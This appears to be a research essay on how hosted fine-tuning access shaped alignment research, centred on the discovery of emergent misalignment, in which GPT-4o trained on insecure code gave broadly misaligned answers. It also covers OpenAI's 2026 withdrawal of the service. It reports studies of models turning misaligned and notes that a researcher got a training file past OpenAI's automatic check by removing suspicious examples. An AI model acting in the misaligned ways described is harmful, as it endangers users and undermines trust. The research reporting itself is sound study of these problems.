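| Berglund and colleagues, 2023 | Vanderbilt, Oxford, Apollo Research and others | GPT-3, Llama-1 | OpenAI's API, with credits from OpenAI; open weights | Models that learn "A is B" fail to infer "B is A" |
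| *Connecting the Dots*, 2024 | UC Berkeley, Toronto and others | GPT-3.5, GPT-4; Llama 3 on one task | OpenAI's API, with credits from OpenAI; open weights | Models can infer a fact that no single training example states |
| Binder and colleagues, 2024 | UC San Diego, Truthful AI and others | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B | OpenAI's API, with credits from OpenAI and Anthropic; another hosted service for Llama | Models can predict some of their own behaviour better than other models can |
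| Subliminal learning, 2025 | Cloud and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 family, Qwen2.5-7B | OpenAI's API; open weights | A model can pick up another's traits from number sequences |
| Betley and colleagues, 2026 | Truthful AI, Center on Long-Term Risk and others | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OpenAI's API; open weights | Training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment |
| Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* | University of Chicago | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 | Open weights | In small open models, subliminal learning depends on the training method |
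| Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* | Carnegie Mellon | Five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights | Open weights | The spread of bad behaviour depends on which layers the training changes |

Each study that used OpenAI's service examined behavior that a model showed after training but that its training data did not directly teach. Each also trained at least one open-weight model, so none relied completely on OpenAI. The table contains well-known examples, so it cannot show what share of alignment research such studies made up or whether that share was growing.

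### Questions the services could not answer

The gap in access was clearest in the study of a model's internals. Outside researchers could establish that fine-tuned GPT-4o behaved badly but, unlike OpenAI's staff, they could not look inside it for the cause. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports an internal feature, corresponding to a misaligned persona, that controls emergent misalignment. The company's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes unprompted suicide recommendations from a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that the company used for internal evaluations. Outsiders seeking an explanation had to look for a similar effect in an open-weight model and hope that the cause was the same.

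Researchers using hosted services also could not change pretraining, and work on the reversal curse shows how much that could matter. Berglund and colleagues tried adding facts in both orders, including paraphrases, and rewriting statements as questions and answers, but none of these changes to the data helped. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) instead changed the training objective for Llama and improved its accuracy on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) at FAIR, Meta's AI laboratory, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and certain other phrases intact in the reversed text. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. Researchers could discover the problem through a hosted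 service, but both of these remedies required control of training.

The choice of fine-tuning method can also be the thing a researcher wants to study. Mukherjee and colleagues trained open-weight models to give unsafe medical advice and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice about home repairs. If p_in is the rate of unsafe answers on the trained topic and p_out the rate on the other topic, their results roughly followed a straight line,

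Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. The slope, β, measures how quickly unsafe behaviour on the other topic rises as the model learns it on the trained one.

Researchers trained models on unsafe medical advice and measured how much unsafe advice the models then gave about home repairs. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line relating the two. It gave less unsafe advice about home repairs because it had learned the unsafe medical advice less well. Changing which layers they trained changed the line's slope, which was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Hosted services let customers adjust the length of training and scale the learning rate, but OpenAI's did not let them choose the layers. Someone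 using only that service could have concluded that learning the task could not be separated from spreading the unsafe behaviour to other topics.

By contrast, when the researchers trained models to flatter users excessively, the flattery spread to other topics about equally whichever layers they trained, so the choice of layers matters only for some behaviours.

Researchers studying subliminal learning face a related difficulty because they do not know which training method OpenAI used. Nief and colleagues used number sequences to pass a preference for particular animals from one model to another. They trained the second model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computation because it trains only a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Between Qwen models, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64.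 The transfer weakened at much higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

Later work concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but the original study had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. Binder and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes OpenAI's jobs as changing the full set of weights. If that is true of the models in the original study, the conclusion about LoRA does not apply to them, though it might if OpenAI used LoRA. Outsiders can't settle this by experimenting on the service because they can't change its fine-tuning method.

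A researcher Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 suspected that OpenAI trained only a small part of the model, but could not verify this. The researcher had used a similar method on another model to make the two roughly comparable.

Hosted fine-tuning also concentrated attention on OpenAI's models. Anthropic never let outsiders fine-tune its strongest models, so experiments that required training a leading closed model tended to use GPT. Binder and colleagues had compute credits from Anthropic and a co-author who worked there, but they trained models from OpenAI and Meta. As a result, researchers know more about how GPT models generalise from narrow training than about how Claude models do.

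Availability does not fully explain the preference for GPT, since Google also sold fine-tuning for Gemini. OpenAI had opened its service earlier and given credits to several of these groups. Later researchers also had a scientific reason to keep using GPT, since it made their results easier to compare with earlier ones.

### Mentors, funders, publicity and better models

The rise of these studies might owe more to a few people's interests than to the service. Owain Evans, of Truthful AI, co-wrote *The Reversal Curse*, *Connecting the Dots*, *Looking Inward* and the insecure-code study by Betley and colleagues. The contributions statement in *Looking Inward* credits him with the original idea, supervision and funding. If one mentor accounts for much of a line of research, it may reflect that person's taste, and they might have pursued it with whatever models were available.

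The influence of mentors is a serious alternative explanation for the choice of questions in the best-known studies, though access could also have had an effect. A mentor who supervises several junior researchers has to pick projects those researchers can finish, and hosted fine-tuning made experiments on generalisation easier to finish. Mentors' influence is a weaker explanation for work by unconnected groups, such as the studies from Chicago and Carnegie Mellon, but those groups used open-weight models, so their work is not evidence for an effect of hosted access either.

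Funders and fellowships also contributed. Felix Binder did his work on *Looking Inward* during the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research centre, and an Open Philanthropy grant supported Evans and James Chua. *Connecting the Dots* acknowledges the same fellowship and funder. Astra later supported *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), on emergent misalignment from reward hacking, and the Anthropic Fellows program supported *Introspection Adapters* (2026), on training models to report their learned behaviours.

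Acknowledgements like these show who funded the work, but not whether the funder or the researchers proposed the topic. They also do not rule out that funding and access acted together. A short fellowship and a fast training service both favour quick experiments, so there might have been fewer studies on generalisation if either had been missing.

Publicity can make a topic grow after its first success. Betley and colleagues report that their work attracted considerable attention after they released an early version in February 2025, and that other groups soon found emergent misalignment with other datasets and in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters. Much of this later growth did not need OpenAI's service, but hosted access could still have mattered at the beginning by making the effect easier to find. A count of all papers on emergent misalignment would therefore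 mix growth due to publicity with any due to access.

Perhaps researchers began asking these questions because models had become capable enough to give interesting results. Of the explanations that compete with access, this one is the hardest to separate from it. Binder and colleagues found no clear evidence of introspection in GPT-3.5 and suspected that it was not capable enough. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where *Connecting the Dots* compared them. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker recent models and more than twice as common in GPT-4.1 as in GPT-4o.

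Ability cannot be the whole explanation, because the reversal curse appeared in every size of model that Berglund and colleagues tested, including small ones. In the other studies, ability and access are closely connected, because OpenAI's best tunable models were more capable than the open-weight models a small group could easily train. A researcher who needed a more capable model therefore had a reason to use the hosted service. This advantage narrowed once large open-weight models became available. Llama 3.1 70B already showed the introspection effect in 2024, and Binder and colleagues trained it through Fireworks' hosted service. Hosting makes a model convenient to train whether or not its weights are open.

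### The counterexample of interpretability

A research field can grow without hosted access to the leading models. Hosted services gave interpretability researchers almost nothing to work with, yet interpretability was the largest group in Bucknall and Trager's sample, with 25 of the 66 papers. Fourteen of these used models that the researchers or their organisations had built, nine used open models, two used a mixture, and none relied on an API alone. The later experiments in *Modelpedia* that changed a model also used open-weight models almost exclusively.

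Interpretability researchers tended to choose questions they could study with open-weight models. According to Bucknall and Trager, most interpretability work at the time used small models, some with only one layer, partly because the available methods were too demanding for the largest ones. Limited access to frontier-scale models therefore did little harm to much of the field, but it did more harm when researchers wanted to explain an ability that small models lacked. One interviewee wanted to know how models keep track of variables, such as "let X denote sunflowers". GPT-4 did this easily but large open models struggled, which made the interviewee doubt whether the open models were worth studying for that purpose.

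Interpretability therefore shows that a topic can grow without hosted access, although hosted access may still have made research on generalisation grow faster. It also suggests that access should matter most when the behaviour of interest appears only in models that researchers cannot download or afford to train.

By 2026 that condition applied less often to questions about generalisation. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) studied introspection by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a university group to train, and the Chicago and Carnegie Mellon groups also worked with small models. These studies address much the same questions as the earlier ones, which suggests that researchers' interest in the topic does not depend on a hosted service. They cannot show whether the topic would have become popular as early without hosted services.

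The evidence so far best supports the claim that access affected which models researchers trained and which parts of training they could vary. The 2023 interviews make it plausible that access also affected their choice of topics, but nobody has measured this.

### How to measure the effect

The most useful data would be a monthly count of alignment papers by topic and method, from before OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 until well after it began closing the service in May 2026. The count should separate papers that fine-tuned a closed model, papers that fine-tuned an open-weight model, and papers that only sent prompts. It should also record when each project first became public, since journal publication can come a year later.

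A rise in fine-tuning papers after a service opens would be weak evidence by itself, because the whole field was growing. Papers that only send prompts offer a comparison. If F is the growth factor for papers on generalisation after fine-tuning, and C the growth factor for prompting papers over the same months, the excess growth is

F / C.

If fine-tuning papers tripled while prompting papers doubled, for example, the excess would be a factor of 1.5. That factor would still include the effects of anything else that favoured fine-tuning at the time, such as a new grant programme or a famous result.

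The closing of a fine-tuning service is a better test of whether access influences research questions than its opening. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, researchers gained both access and a more capable model to train. When the company closes the service, researchers lose access, but the models remain as capable as before, and mentors and funders mostly stay the same. If work on generalisation then declines relative to prompting research, access probably mattered to the choice of topic. It mattered mainly to the choice of model if researchers continue with the same questions on Qwen. The test is imperfect because open-weight models were improving in 2026 and researchers could rush to finish experiments before the service closed.

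Each of the other explanations would produce a different pattern. If mentors' tastes were responsible, mentors should keep working on the topic when they change models, and it should spread mainly through their former students. If publicity was responsible, papers should surge after a famous result, including among groups that never used OpenAI's service. If funding was responsible, papers should increase after grant rounds and fellowship intakes. If model capability was the main cause, the same experiments should appear on open-weight models as soon as those become capable enough, even when no convenient service exists.

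OpenAI's records could provide the cleanest comparison. Its Researcher Access Program had to choose among applicants, so it presumably rejected some proposals narrowly. If those applicants studied the same questions as the successful ones using other models, the credits had little effect on the research agenda, but if they changed topic, the effect was large. Without those records, the easiest option is to repeat the 2023 interviews with researchers who used hosted fine-tuning, and ask what they stopped working on when it closed.

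## Emergent misalignment as a test of that influence

Until somebody repeats those interviews, the history of a single finding, emergent misalignment, is some of the best evidence about access. It is the best-known result of hosted fine-tuning, and one of its discoverers has written about how the discovery happened, including the points at which it nearly didn't. Would anyone have found it by early 2025 if OpenAI had not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-4o?

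### A leftover experiment

In autumn 2024 Jan Betley, of Truthful AI, was working with colleagues on a different paper, *Tell Me About Yourself*. They trained models to behave in a certain way, such as making risky choices, and tested whether the models could describe that behaviour. The team submitted the paper to a conference with an October 1 deadline but decided to run more experiments before releasing it.

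In a blog post, *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley describes returning to a failed experiment. The plan was to train a model to write insecure code and ask whether it knew it was doing so. OpenAI's automatic check had rejected the training file. Betley removed examples that looked suspicious, and the service accepted the rest.

While trying out the trained model, Betley asked it how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. The experiment was about code, and he does not know why he asked. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested checking whether the model really was misaligned. The model refused a request for dangerous instructions, but when they asked it about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

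Several of these steps could easily have gone differently. The team later found that the effect was very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so with a stricter check by OpenAI, they would probably have missed it. The final wording of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, and Betley had asked it far fewer than a hundred times.

Betley gives two reasons for using OpenAI's service. The effect was much stronger in GPT-4o than in any open-weight model the team tried, and the service made it easy to test one design after another. Only convenience can explain the original choice, because nobody knew about the effect yet, but the strength of the effect in GPT-4o helps explain why the choice turned out well.

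In the finished study, the trained GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80% of test tasks. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team selected because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, on insecure code that the user had asked for, and on examples of complying with harmful requests. None of these models showed similar misalignment. The models trained on unrequested insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

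The rate reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two months after the paper's first public version. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an 80,000 Hours interview by Qureshi (2026), Evans suggests that weaker models show less of the effect because they may not understand what is wrong with giving an inexperienced programmer flawed code without a warning. He also says that researchers do not yet understand well how the effect changes with a model's strength.

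### Who could look at what

Researchers needed more access to explain emergent misalignment than to find it. Betley and colleagues tested the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B throughout training. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ first on the coding task and then, after about 40 steps, in their alignment. Misalignment kept growing in the models trained on insecure code. The team concluded that stopping training early would not be a simple fix. Schreiber and Goldstein, who saved copies of other open-weight models during training, reached the opposite conclusion. Outside researchers could not have settled the disagreement using GPT-4o because they could not test it at such short intervals during training.

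The open weights also let the team test a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant. Some people suspected that this later training caused the effect, as Evans recounts in *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 talk. OpenAI did not sell a base version of GPT-4o for outsiders to train. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder answered every question with code, so the team put the questions inside a template for a small web application. In that format, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, which is evidence against the suspicion. The rate itself is less reliable, because it can be hard to distinguish hostile answers from more insecure code in that format.

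OpenAI published its explanation, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in June 2025, four months after the discovery. The company's researchers first extended the finding by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused broad misalignment. Customers could have run these experiments themselves, but the next steps required access to the model's internals.

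The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, few of them active at once. They used some of GPT-4o's own pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. To find out which of these caused misalignment, they changed the model's activations directly,

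h′ = h + c·d,

where h is the activation at one layer, d is the direction that represents the feature, and c sets the strength and sign of the push.

Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The researchers named the most effective one "toxic persona". It responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it produced fewer of them. These results are much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, though steering at high strengths also made some answers incoherent.

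OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later added that some features lose activity during the harmful training, and that restoring them can realign the model. This too required access to the model's internals. Further training can reverse misalignment without that access, and OpenAI brought its insecure-code model back to 0% misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tried a similar repair as customers. They retrained misaligned GPT-4.1 models on correct answers, but this only partly worked in the smaller versions.

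The gap in access became an issue when *Nature* reviewed the paper. According to the *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that the main result rested on GPT-4o and that the paper did not satisfactorily explain why the result occurred. In reply, Betley and colleagues cited the features OpenAI had identified and other groups' work on open-weight models, and the editor agreed that they did not need to repeat those experiments. The article's best evidence about what happens inside GPT-4o therefore comes from OpenAI, and was available only because the company had studied the question and published its findings.

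### Small models that anyone can train

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was a poor substitute for GPT-4o for outsiders who wanted to explain the effect. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, and only 67% of its answers were coherent. The same data had no effect on the ordinary chat version of the Qwen model.

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues solved the problem by changing the data, training open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. In the best result, a model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the smallest of which had half a billion parameters.

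The rates below come from several studies that used the original eight questions or similar ones, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Who could fine-tune it | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's customers | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's customers | Insecure code | About 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's customers | Bad medical advice | 48% |
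| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Anyone | Insecure code | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Anyone | Insecure code | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Anyone | Bad medical advice | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Anyone | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 18% to 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Anyone | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Up to 9% |

GPT-4.1 showed almost the same level of emergent misalignment whether it was fine-tuned on code or on medical advice, but Qwen3-32B showed it only with medical advice. The closed models' advantage was therefore largest on code, the dataset that the discoverers happened to be using.

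Small models also let outsiders study how the effect works. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that a single minimal add-on, attached to one of a Qwen model's 48 layers, could produce misaligned answers up to 21.5% of the time. OpenAI recommended the group's models to other researchers. In a May 2025 project, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program found persona features like OpenAI's in small Llama and Qwen models, but stopped pursuing the idea after learning of OpenAI's study. Outsiders were therefore at most a few months behind OpenAI on the general mechanism.

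By 2026 this kind of work no longer needed a company's help. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model into another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when given a random direction instead. The effect is small, but producing it required control of both models' internals.

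### The case that access was necessary

A weak effect is easy to miss. If a fraction p of a model's answers is misaligned, someone who reads ten of them will see at least one misaligned answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

At GPT-4o's misalignment rate of 20%, ten answers would have an 89% chance of revealing the problem. At Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's rate of 6%, the chance falls to 46%, and because a third of that model's answers were incoherent, a reader could easily have dismissed one hostile answer as a sign of a damaged model. The comparison favors GPT-4o because the team chose the eight questions after seeing how it behaved. At the 5% rate for the question about humans and AIs, ten answers would have revealed the problem only 40% of the time.

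Choosing a different open-weight model might not have helped. In Schreiber and Goldstein's later tests of twelve such models, insecure code had a consistent effect in only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both have more than 200 billion parameters and came out after the discovery. A team that had the insecure-code data in late 2024 and used only open-weight models would probably have seen little or no effect.

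Theory would not have led researchers to look for the effect either. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical argument predicting it, and when his team described the experiment to people without revealing the result, they did not expect it. A *Nature* referee argued that earlier work had already traced a model's refusal of harmful requests to a single direction in its activations, so it was no surprise that narrow training could undo refusal in general. Betley and colleagues replied that their models still refused most such requests and misbehaved when asked harmless questions, which seems a sufficient answer.

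Another group came close to the same discovery at about the same time. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro became more toxic after training on wrong answers to trivia questions. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff now describe that result as an early instance of emergent misalignment. It means the discovery depended less on Betley's luck, and less on OpenAI, since Google's model also showed the effect. But both groups fine-tuned closed models through a provider's service, so neither could have used this method if providers had withdrawn hosted fine-tuning.

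### The case that it only came sooner

The strongest evidence that provider support was not necessary is that researchers already had the materials to make the discovery with open-weight models. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, before Betley returned to the insecure-code experiment, and Llama 3.1 was already out. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later found the effect in both families. They used GPT-4o to write some of their training data, but that takes only ordinary paid access, and another capable model could have written it. *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, by a small team, similarly reports that training on dangerous medical advice caused severe misalignment in a smaller open-weight model.

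These groups knew what they were looking for, so their success is weaker evidence of what researchers would have found in 2024. Without that knowledge, someone would have needed another reason to train a model on bad advice and then test it on unrelated topics. The trivia experiment suggests that such reasons existed, because its designers wanted to study deception and also checked for toxicity. The same project could plausibly have been done on a Llama model.

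Wrong trivia answers may also have been a better starting point than insecure code. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on each. They scored harmfulness from zero to one, using the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. The trivia models averaged 0.71 and the code models 0.39. For GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, the scores were 0.73 and 0.21. If that pattern holds for open-weight models, a group with the right data could have noticed the effect without a frontier-scale model.

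Company staff, who can train their own models without a public service, might also have found emergent misalignment, though it is hard to say how soon. Evans recounts that Anthropic used "helpful-only" models internally, meant to answer any request, without realising that they had become somewhat misaligned. People with full access can evidently overlook the effect when they aren't testing for it, and they may not publish what they do find.

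On this evidence, hosted fine-tuning probably sped up the discovery of emergent misalignment but was not necessary for it. Without it, the discovery could plausibly have come several months to a year or two later, though this is a guess. Qwen3-235B, one of the two open-weight models in which training on insecure code reliably produced the effect, came out in April 2025, but few small groups could train a model that large. Researchers could have found the effect by training on bad advice or trivia at any time after the middle of 2024, but that could also have taken years, because somebody had to think of asking an unusual question.

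It also matters whether the researchers needed GPT-4o's strength or just an easy way to start a fine-tuning job and question the resulting model. Only OpenAI could supply GPT-4o, but a hosted service for open-weight models could have been just as easy to use. Betley's account supports both explanations, because convenience got the experiment started and a stronger model made its result visible.

### Reasoning from a famous success

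Emergent misalignment shows one way access can affect what researchers discover. A cheap side experiment on a strong model revealed behaviour that was faint in the alternatives. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens. Betley wonders whether other people come just as close to something interesting and miss it. Such near misses don't lead to papers, whether they happen on OpenAI's machines or on rented ones.

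Famous findings are a selected sample in another way. Suppose researchers run 400 exploratory experiments on hosted closed models and 100 on open-weight models, and one in a hundred of either kind turns up a surprise. Four of the five surprises would then come from closed models, even though an experiment on an open-weight model was just as likely to produce one. The count would reflect where researchers were working, not whether closed models were better places to look.

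The choice of this case also biases the result toward making provider access look important, since emergent misalignment is known partly as a finding from hosted fine-tuning. A history that began with the refusal direction, which researchers discovered in open-weight models, would make provider access look unimportant.

A fairer test would start from a list of surprising findings chosen without regard to the models involved, such as every one reported at a particular conference. For each finding, researchers would repeat the first successful experiment on the best open-weight models available at the time of the original experiment and record how strong the effect was. The 2024 versions of Qwen and Llama can still be downloaded, so the open-weight experiments can be run later, but any new measurement on a fine-tuned GPT-4o depends on what OpenAI still allows.

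## Withdrawal of models and services

OpenAI plans to remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on January 14, 2027, along with every version that customers have fine-tuned. Researchers will then be unable to run new measurements on any fine-tuned GPT-4o, including the misaligned models from the insecure-code experiment. The paper about those models will have been public for less than two years.

The harm from a withdrawal depends on what researchers can no longer do. They may be unable to check a reported result by running the same experiment on the same model, or to extend the result, for example with a comparison model trained on different data. They may also lose a tuned model, which can take many attempts to produce.

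### Four ways access can end

A provider can retire a snapshot, which ends access to that model and to everything trained from it. It can also close a training service but continue to serve the models. A government can order a provider to cut users off. A provider can also release a new model and never let outsiders train it. This removes no existing access, but it stalls research that has to keep up with new models.

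| What happens | Example | Exact repetition | Extension | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider retires a snapshot | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, January 2027 | Impossible | Impossible on that model | Lost |
| A provider closes its training service | OpenAI, May 2026 to January 2027 | Old tuned models can answer the same questions again, but nobody can retrain them | New questions only | Available until its base model goes |
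| A government orders a cut-off | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Impossible while the order lasts | Impossible while the order lasts | Out of reach while the order lasts |
| A provider never opens a new model to training | The GPT-5 family | Unaffected for older models | Impossible on the new model | Never exists |

Closing a training service does less visible damage than retiring a model, because a research group can still query the model it has already tuned. But the group cannot train another with a different random seed, so its finding rests on the runs it has already paid for. In either case, a group loses less if it has saved more of its models' output.

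### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, which customers can start without negotiating a contract. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one from that day. On July 2, OpenAI extended the restriction to organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

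Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email in which OpenAI gave its reasons. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 followed instructions and formats much better, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". This may well be true of OpenAI's business customers, but alignment researchers who study the effects of training itself cannot replace fine-tuning with prompting.

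Outside observers suspected that OpenAI was also short of processors. Latent.Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) argues that the decision makes sense if the shortage was extreme, and groups it with the company's retreat from its video model Sora. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the two explanations are compatible, since a company short of processors would naturally cut a service that fewer customers needed.

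The models that customers had already trained were on a separate timetable. In April, two weeks before the closure, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove several older models. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini were due to be shut off on October 23, along with tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002, the successors to the original GPT-3 models. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), a Brazilian report from four days later, confirms that the shutoff went ahead.

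Although o4-mini was a small model, its loss mattered to researchers because it was the only one that OpenAI's self-serve customers could train with reinforcement learning. They therefore lost that method nearly eleven weeks before the service officially ended. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* had encouraged safety researchers to use the API only the year before.

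On October 14 OpenAI announced the shutdown of the models that alignment researchers had used most. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, will shut down on January 14, 2027. Customers who fine-tune a model on the last permitted day will be able to use it for about a week. OpenAI recommends replacing all four with GPT-6 Luna, but customers cannot fine-tune it. The technology site Digital Matters noted in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that customers have no OpenAI model left to retrain on.

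OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but in this case it gave three months and no reason for the shorter period. Customers had few warnings. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave ChatGPT but said that nothing would change in the API "at this time". In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer reassured another that GPT-4.1 would get six months' notice. The January withdrawal date still stood on December 4, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

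OpenAI's wording also made planning harder. The company told customers that tuned models would run until it "deprecated" the base model. OpenAI defines a model as deprecated from the day it announces the model's retirement, so tuned versions of GPT-4.1 would have stopped running on October 14. In practice, tuned models run until the shutdown date, as a contributor to the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* explained to a worried customer.

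Earlier retirements were no better guide. When OpenAI announced the retirement of an early GPT-3.5 snapshot in November 2023, it exempted versions that customers had fine-tuned. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned that this assurance was still on the same page as the 2026 notices but did not apply to them.

OpenAI had also removed customers' fine-tuned models once before, on January 4, 2024, when it shut down its original fine-tuning system and every model trained with it. These probably included the GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues had trained for *The Reversal Curse* (2023). Customers could then fine-tune a newer OpenAI model on the same training file, which they will not be able to do in 2027.

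Some recent studies depend partly on models or services that will be withdrawn within a year of the studies' publication. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026) uses GPT-4.1 partly because it was the largest frontier model that outsiders could train through OpenAI's public service. Its experiments train each model in two stages, with five random seeds, so anyone trying a different second stage on GPT-4.1 would need to start from the models tuned in the first.

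*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open-weight Qwen models, and also used GPT-4o to score the alignment of all four models' answers. After January, even a group that repeats only the Qwen half of the study on its own machines will need another grader, and will have to check that it scores answers as GPT-4o did. Both studies also trained open-weight models, so their general claims do not depend on OpenAI alone.

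Few alignment researchers have commented publicly on the closure. Most recorded reactions come from developers on OpenAI's forum, one of whom complained that the remaining products offered "no aspect of machine learning experimentation". Another had found prompts insufficient for giving a character a consistent personality and used a tuned GPT-4.1 instead. It is unclear why researchers have said so little. Some may have already moved to open-weight models, and those with active accounts could still train models when the closure was announced.

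### The frontier closed earlier

OpenAI never offered self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-5, whose first snapshot dates from August 7, 2025. It plans to shut that snapshot down sixteen months later, on December 11, 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 in September, but has no entry up to early November that reopens fine-tuning for either model.

When OpenAI announced the closure, outsiders had already been unable to train its leading model for nine months. They lost that ability without notice, because a company does not have to announce what it is not offering. The closure mainly stopped outsiders from checking and extending results on older models.

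Only OpenAI can run the obvious next experiment on emergent misalignment, which was more than twice as common in GPT-4.1 as in GPT-4o. The experiment would repeat the training on GPT-5 and GPT-6 to see whether the rate keeps rising or whether newer safety training has lowered it.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep GPT-5 closed to training. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards for little money, and the danger grows with the model's abilities. But the company did not give this reason in the email that Sawers quotes, and it would not explain why OpenAI also offers less to researchers who only send prompts to GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model available in September. Customers cannot adjust how randomly Astra picks its words or see the probability it assigned to each one, though they could do both with earlier models.

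### A fellowship that began in September 2026

For a scholar who starts a five-month fellowship on September 15, 2026, the options for fine-tuning an OpenAI model depend on the account's history.

| Organisation's account | New training | Queries to models it has already trained |
|---|---|---|
| New: has never run a fine-tuning job | None since May 7 | None to query |
| Dormant: trained models earlier, but queried none of them in the 60 days before July 2 | None since July 2 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini versions until October 23; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions until January 14 |
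| Active: queried a tuned model in those 60 days | Until January 6 | The same dates as for a dormant account |

A researcher with a new account can only send prompts to OpenAI's ordinary models. A researcher with a dormant account can still test models their organisation trained in earlier years. That might be enough to study how misaligned models describe themselves, for example, but not for a project that needs to train a model on a new dataset.

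Only the active account allows the planned project. The scholar can train GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Training o4-mini or GPT-4.1 nano would be unwise, since any result would be lost after 38 days.

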